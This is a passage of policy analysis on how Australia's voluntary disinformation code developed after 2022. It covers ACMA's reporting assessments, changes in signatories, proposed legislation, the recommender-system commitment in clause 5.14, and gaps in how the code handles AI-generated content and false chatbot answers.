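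According to the summary of that report, ACMA's *Digital platforms’ efforts under voluntary arrangements to combat disinformation and misinformation*, the eight signatories provided 170 datasets, of which 117 were specific to Australia. By this stage, the main shortage was of data that could be tracked over time. Only 27 of the Australian datasets covered three years or more, and Microsoft supplied 25 of those. Google supplied the most Australian datasets, 45, but none covered three years.

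By ACMA's fifth report, in November 2026, most signatories provided a substantial proportion of Australian data, according to Telecompaper's *ACMA calls for more consistent reporting under Australian disinformation code*, but ACMA still found gaps in standard metrics and comparability. It had been asking for common indicators since before the 2022 review. In its 2025 review, DIGI asked whether a common set of metrics was achievable.

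### Who left and who joined

The code had eight signatories at the time of the 2022 review and seven in November 2026.

- **X, formerly Twitter, left in 2023.** DIGI removed it for non-compliance, after the independent complaints sub-committee upheld a complaint from Reset Australia.
- **Twitch joined in February 2024.** It accepted every outcome except the one on political advertising, because it doesn't allow political ads.
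- **Legitimate joined in May 2024**, bringing the total to nine, and was no longer a signatory when its first transparency report would have been due for assessment in 2025.
- **Adobe is missing from the 2026 list.** It was still a signatory in September 2025, and the reason for its departure is unclear.

The removal of X shows that the complaints facility can have consequences. That was far from clear in mid-2022, when the facility had never received an eligible complaint. But removal is the heaviest penalty available, and it released X from the duty to report. In April 2024 ACMA asked signatories and six other companies how they had handled misinformation about two stabbing attacks in Sydney, at Bondi Junction and at a church in Wakeley. Brookes reported in *Watchdog lashes platforms’ ‘patchy’ misinformation data again* that X supplied nothing.

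DIGI had widened clause 4.1 partly so that work like Adobe's would fit, and the opt-in rule let Adobe accept only five of the eleven outcomes in 2025, the fewest of any signatory. This flexibility may have helped to recruit Adobe, but the company is no longer a signatory. Apple accepted seven outcomes in 2025, Redbubble and Twitch ten, and Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok all eleven. Four of the eight companies had therefore accepted every outcome, compared with the five of eight that DIGI had cited in 2022.

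### Legislation after 2022

In January 2023, weeks after DIGI published the revised code, the government announced that it would legislate to give ACMA new powers. It released a draft bill for comment that June. The bill would have let ACMA collect information from platforms, including those outside the code, and intervene in stages if voluntary efforts proved ineffective. DIGI made 47 recommendations, including a narrower scope and stronger safeguards on how ACMA could use its powers.

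The government brought a revised bill to parliament in 2024 but withdrew it at the end of the year. The bill would have required platforms to publish their policies on misinformation, the results of their risk assessments, and plans for helping users to recognise false content, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Transparency, integrity and compliance measures for digital platform providers*. These duties would have dealt with part of the problem that ACMA kept finding in the voluntary reports.

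A different online safety measure, the Digital Duty of Care Bill, reached the Senate in 2026. Its main duty concerns seriously harmful material and conduct and the protection of children, with a separate category of excluded material, according to the outline in the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026). Misinformation is not a separate category in that outline, and it is unclear whether a false post could come within the duty as seriously harmful material. The bill amends the Online Safety Act, which the eSafety Commissioner enforces, so it is not an obvious substitute for the powers over misinformation that ACMA first requested in 2021.

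## Recommender systems and AI-generated content

In December 2022 DIGI added outcome 1e to the code, which concerns recommender systems, the automated systems that choose and rank what people see in a feed. DIGI had not proposed this outcome in June. DIGI made no similar addition for AI-generated content, although OpenAI had released ChatGPT about three weeks earlier.

### What Outcome 1e requires

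Clause 5.14 sets out the commitment for the new outcome. It applies to services whose main purpose is to spread information to the public. Signatories have to explain how their recommender systems prioritise content there and give users options relating to what the systems suggest. Search engines are exempt. Google therefore has to explain how videos are recommended on YouTube but not how results are ranked in Google Search, and Microsoft has to explain LinkedIn's feed but not Bing's results.

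Outcome 1e is optional, but it binds Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, which had accepted every outcome by 2025.

Clause 5.14 requires little of platforms because it doesn't prescribe any particular setting. Suppose a parent watches one video about vaccine side effects and then finds her feed full of videos claiming that the measles vaccine makes children infertile. The platform could probably satisfy the clause with a "not interested" button and a help page explaining that it ranks videos by what she has watched and what similar viewers liked. It would not have to offer a feed in date order or stop using her viewing history. The compulsory commitment to reduce the spread of misinformation might require it to act on the videos themselves, but only if they met the code's tests of falsity and harm.

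### Where the outcome came from

The most direct request came from the consumer body ACCAN, which wanted signatories to give users tools and educational material for controlling how recommender systems present content and how platforms use their data. Its submission argued that much of the public's concern about misinformation stems from the way platforms are designed. It quoted ACMA's 2021 account of the "rabbit hole", in which someone starts with a reasonable question about vaccine safety and the surrounding discussion leads them to conspiracy websites and groups of like-minded people.

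Others had asked for something similar with less emphasis. Davis and colleagues wanted more accountability and transparency for recommendation algorithms, but mentioned this only in passing while discussing professional news. In 2021, ACMA had called for industry-wide commitments on the risks of platform algorithms. In 2022 it repeated the call only in an attachment listing its earlier findings, though it also urged DIGI to study the EU's new disinformation code and the Digital Services Act.

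ACCAN said it wanted DIGI to adapt Commitment 19 of the EU code. Under that commitment, signatories explain the main criteria their recommender systems use to move information up or down, and give users options. They also report on how effective the new settings have been overall. DIGI's clause resembles the first two parts but has no equivalent of the third, so an Australian signatory can describe a setting in its transparency report without disclosing how many users have used it.

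The Digital Services Act probably influenced the drafting as well. The act, whose text appears in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022), became law in October 2022, two months before DIGI published the revised code. It requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have to change them. It also defines an online platform partly by whether the service disseminates information to the public, which is similar to the limit in clause 5.14.

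The act also requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Platforms had to declare their European user numbers by 17 February 2023 so that regulators could tell which of them faced the strictest rules, according to Verfassungsblog's *Action Recommended* (2023). Several of the code's signatories would have to build a non-profiled feed for Europe anyway, so asking them to offer the same choice in Australia would not have been a large demand. It would have let the parent in the example opt out of the profiled feed as well as get an explanation of it.

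The EU has since tied its voluntary disinformation code more closely to the law. On 1 July 2025, the code became the *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* under the Digital Services Act.

### Is an explanation worth having?

In July 2023, ACMA welcomed the new outcome as one of the revision's improvements. Clause 5.14 is weak, but there is good reason to agree. It requires a platform to explain its ranking whether or not anything in the feed is misinformation, whereas most of the code depends on somebody deciding that a particular post is false and likely to cause Harm. The clause therefore goes a little way towards meeting ACMA's complaint that the code concentrated on individual posts and neglected the systems that spread them.

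Platforms can also suppress content through ranking. In *Recommender systems and algorithms* (2022), a position statement published the same month as the revised code, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, noted that recommender systems routinely make moderation decisions. They may limit the reach of "borderline" posts for everyone, or steer some material away from people it might offend. eSafety accepted that this can slow the spread of such content, but found very little explanation or reporting of the practice. It was also concerned about platforms doing this without warning, and about the effect on people who post about sensitive subjects.

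Davis and colleagues had also argued that platforms didn't have to account for many of their decisions to demote content, because much of that content falls below the code's harm threshold. Outcome 1e provides only general information. A nurse whose accurate posts about vaccine side effects suddenly lose their audience could read that the platform demotes borderline health content, but Clause 5.14 would not entitle her to find out whether it had demoted her posts or to have the decision reviewed.

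### AI-generated content

The code has covered AI-generated content since 2021. Its definition of "Digital Content" includes material produced or altered by automated means, such as an AI algorithm, and the review did not change this wording. A fabricated video can therefore be misinformation or disinformation, just as a fabricated quotation can. However, using AI doesn't make content false. If a candidate uses AI to dub her speech accurately into Mandarin, the dubbed speech is Digital Content but not misinformation.

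The revised code has no commitment specific to generative AI, and hardly anyone had asked for one. None of DIGI's eight questions or seven proposals concerned synthetic media. The submissions from ACMA and the UTS centre did not mention deepfakes, and none of ACCAN's twelve recommendations dealt with them. ACMA's closest point was that Reddit had clarified its ban on misleading or manipulated health information. Davis and colleagues noted that Adobe had recognised people could use its products to make disinformation, but they did so to argue for admitting more kinds of company to the code.

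DIGI adopted a commitment on recommender systems similar to Commitment 19 of the EU code, but it adopted nothing like the EU code's commitment on AI. Under that commitment, Commitment 15, companies work against the manipulative practices prohibited in the proposed Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Brookings, the American research institute. It would be unfair to blame DIGI for failing to anticipate ChatGPT, since its consultation closed in July, before ChatGPT was released, but manipulated video was already a familiar problem.

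Three other parts of the revised code have some bearing on AI-generated content:

- **Clause 5.9** includes provenance technology, which typically attaches a record of origin and edits to a file, among its examples of suitable measures.
- **Clause 4.1** lets companies that make tools for countering disinformation sign the code.
- **Clause 7.1**, on the yearly reassessment of commitments, gives a company that has launched a chatbot or image generator an occasion to consider whether the code should apply to it.

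Provenance is the most useful of these for a fake video, but someone can remove the record by filming a screen, and a missing record proves little while most genuine videos don't have one either. A record also can't show that a caption is honest. Davis and colleagues had raised the case of a genuine news item reposted in a misleading context. Every frame of such an item would be authentic, though a provenance tool might reveal its real date.

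Clause 7.1 relies on each signatory's own judgement. A signatory could launch a chatbot just after its yearly reassessment, wait until the next one, and then decide that no further commitment was relevant.

### Three ways to spread the same falsehood

Suppose that two days before an election, somebody uses AI to make a video of a candidate announcing that she has withdrawn, although she is still running.

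If a network of fake accounts run by bots posts the video thousands of times, this is disinformation, because the claim is verifiably false, it could easily cost the candidate votes, and the accounts are inauthentic. The use of AI makes almost no difference to the analysis, since the result would be the same if the network had used an actress to impersonate the candidate.

One of the candidate's supporters believes the video and shares it with her friends in dismay. This is misinformation, even though she means no harm. A signatory has the same compulsory commitment to take measures against its spread, and might label the video or stop recommending it.

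The code's exemptions could change either result. ACMA's submission noted that the code exempts content produced in good faith for entertainment or education, so it would probably not cover an obvious parody of the candidate. If a rival party paid to run the video as an election ad, the political advertising exemption would apply, unless the party also used inauthentic behaviour to spread it.

Suppose a voter asks a signatory's chatbot who is standing in his electorate, and it replies that a candidate has withdrawn. The answer is verifiably false and may change his vote. But it is hard to call it misinformation, because no user has spread it. It isn't disinformation either, because there are no bots or fake accounts and nobody has tried to manipulate him.

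The harm test is hard to apply here too. A wrong answer to one man is unlikely to threaten an election, but the chatbot might give the same answer to 50,000 people, and together those answers could do as much damage as the video. If the man posts a screenshot, his post can be misinformation, and the platform that hosts it then has a commitment to act. The company behind the chatbot still has no clear commitment to correct the answer for the next person who asks.

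An AI-written summary at the top of search results raises much the same difficulty. The code covers search engines, but the company has generated the false statement itself, and clause 5.14 doesn't help because of the search exemption. DIGI could close most of this gap by extending the definition of misinformation to false content that a signatory's own service generates for users. The existing AI wording in "Digital Content" can't do this alone, because it describes how content is made and the problem is how the content reaches people.

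### ACMA's warning and the response

ACMA raised the issue of AI-generated content in its July 2023 report. Gizmodo Australia quotes its concern that language models could imitate authoritative sources and produce propaganda on a large scale, while image generators could make fake pictures to support a false story. ACMA strongly recommended that DIGI and the signatories consider whether the code dealt adequately with the technology. It also suggested they might need a way to respond to fast-moving problems between formal reviews.

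The second suggestion was arguably the more important, because the next review didn't open until September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT appeared. A different Australian code shows that the industry could move faster. In 2023, it had drafted a code for search engines on seriously harmful material, such as child sexual abuse, when the largest companies announced they would add generative AI to search. Lincoln Daily News reported that Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, considered the draft "clearly no longer fit for purpose" and told the industry to revise it. She approved a new version that year, and DIGI said it had worked hard to reflect developments in generative AI. The obvious difference is that eSafety could refuse to register the search code, whereas ACMA could only make recommendations about the disinformation code.

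DIGI responded to ACMA through its reporting guidelines, which by September 2024 encouraged signatories to explain how they were dealing with AI. ACMA named Google, TikTok and Meta as having done so, but not Microsoft or Adobe, which were both selling generative AI tools by then. Changing the guidelines was quicker than amending the code, but it gave signatories no new commitments.

In its 2024 report, ACMA also said that many platforms were building generative AI models to improve their products while revising their systems to detect AI-generated content and tell users about it. ACMA thought the technology had made it easier to produce misinformation at scale and harder to recognise artificial content, and that it was contributing to inauthentic behaviour.

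Surveys don't show how much of the public's concern about misinformation is due to AI. Most of it existed before ChatGPT, since the share of Australians who were worried was already 69% in 2022 and rose to 75% in 2024 (74% in ACMA's summary of the fourth report).

The second review could make the code less useful against AI-generated falsehoods. UTS said the review's primary question was whether to remove misinformation from the code. If DIGI did so, a fake video posted by bots would still count as disinformation, but a supporter's post of the same video would fall outside the code. This matters more as fakes improve, because a convincing video needs fewer bots once enough people believe it and spread it themselves.
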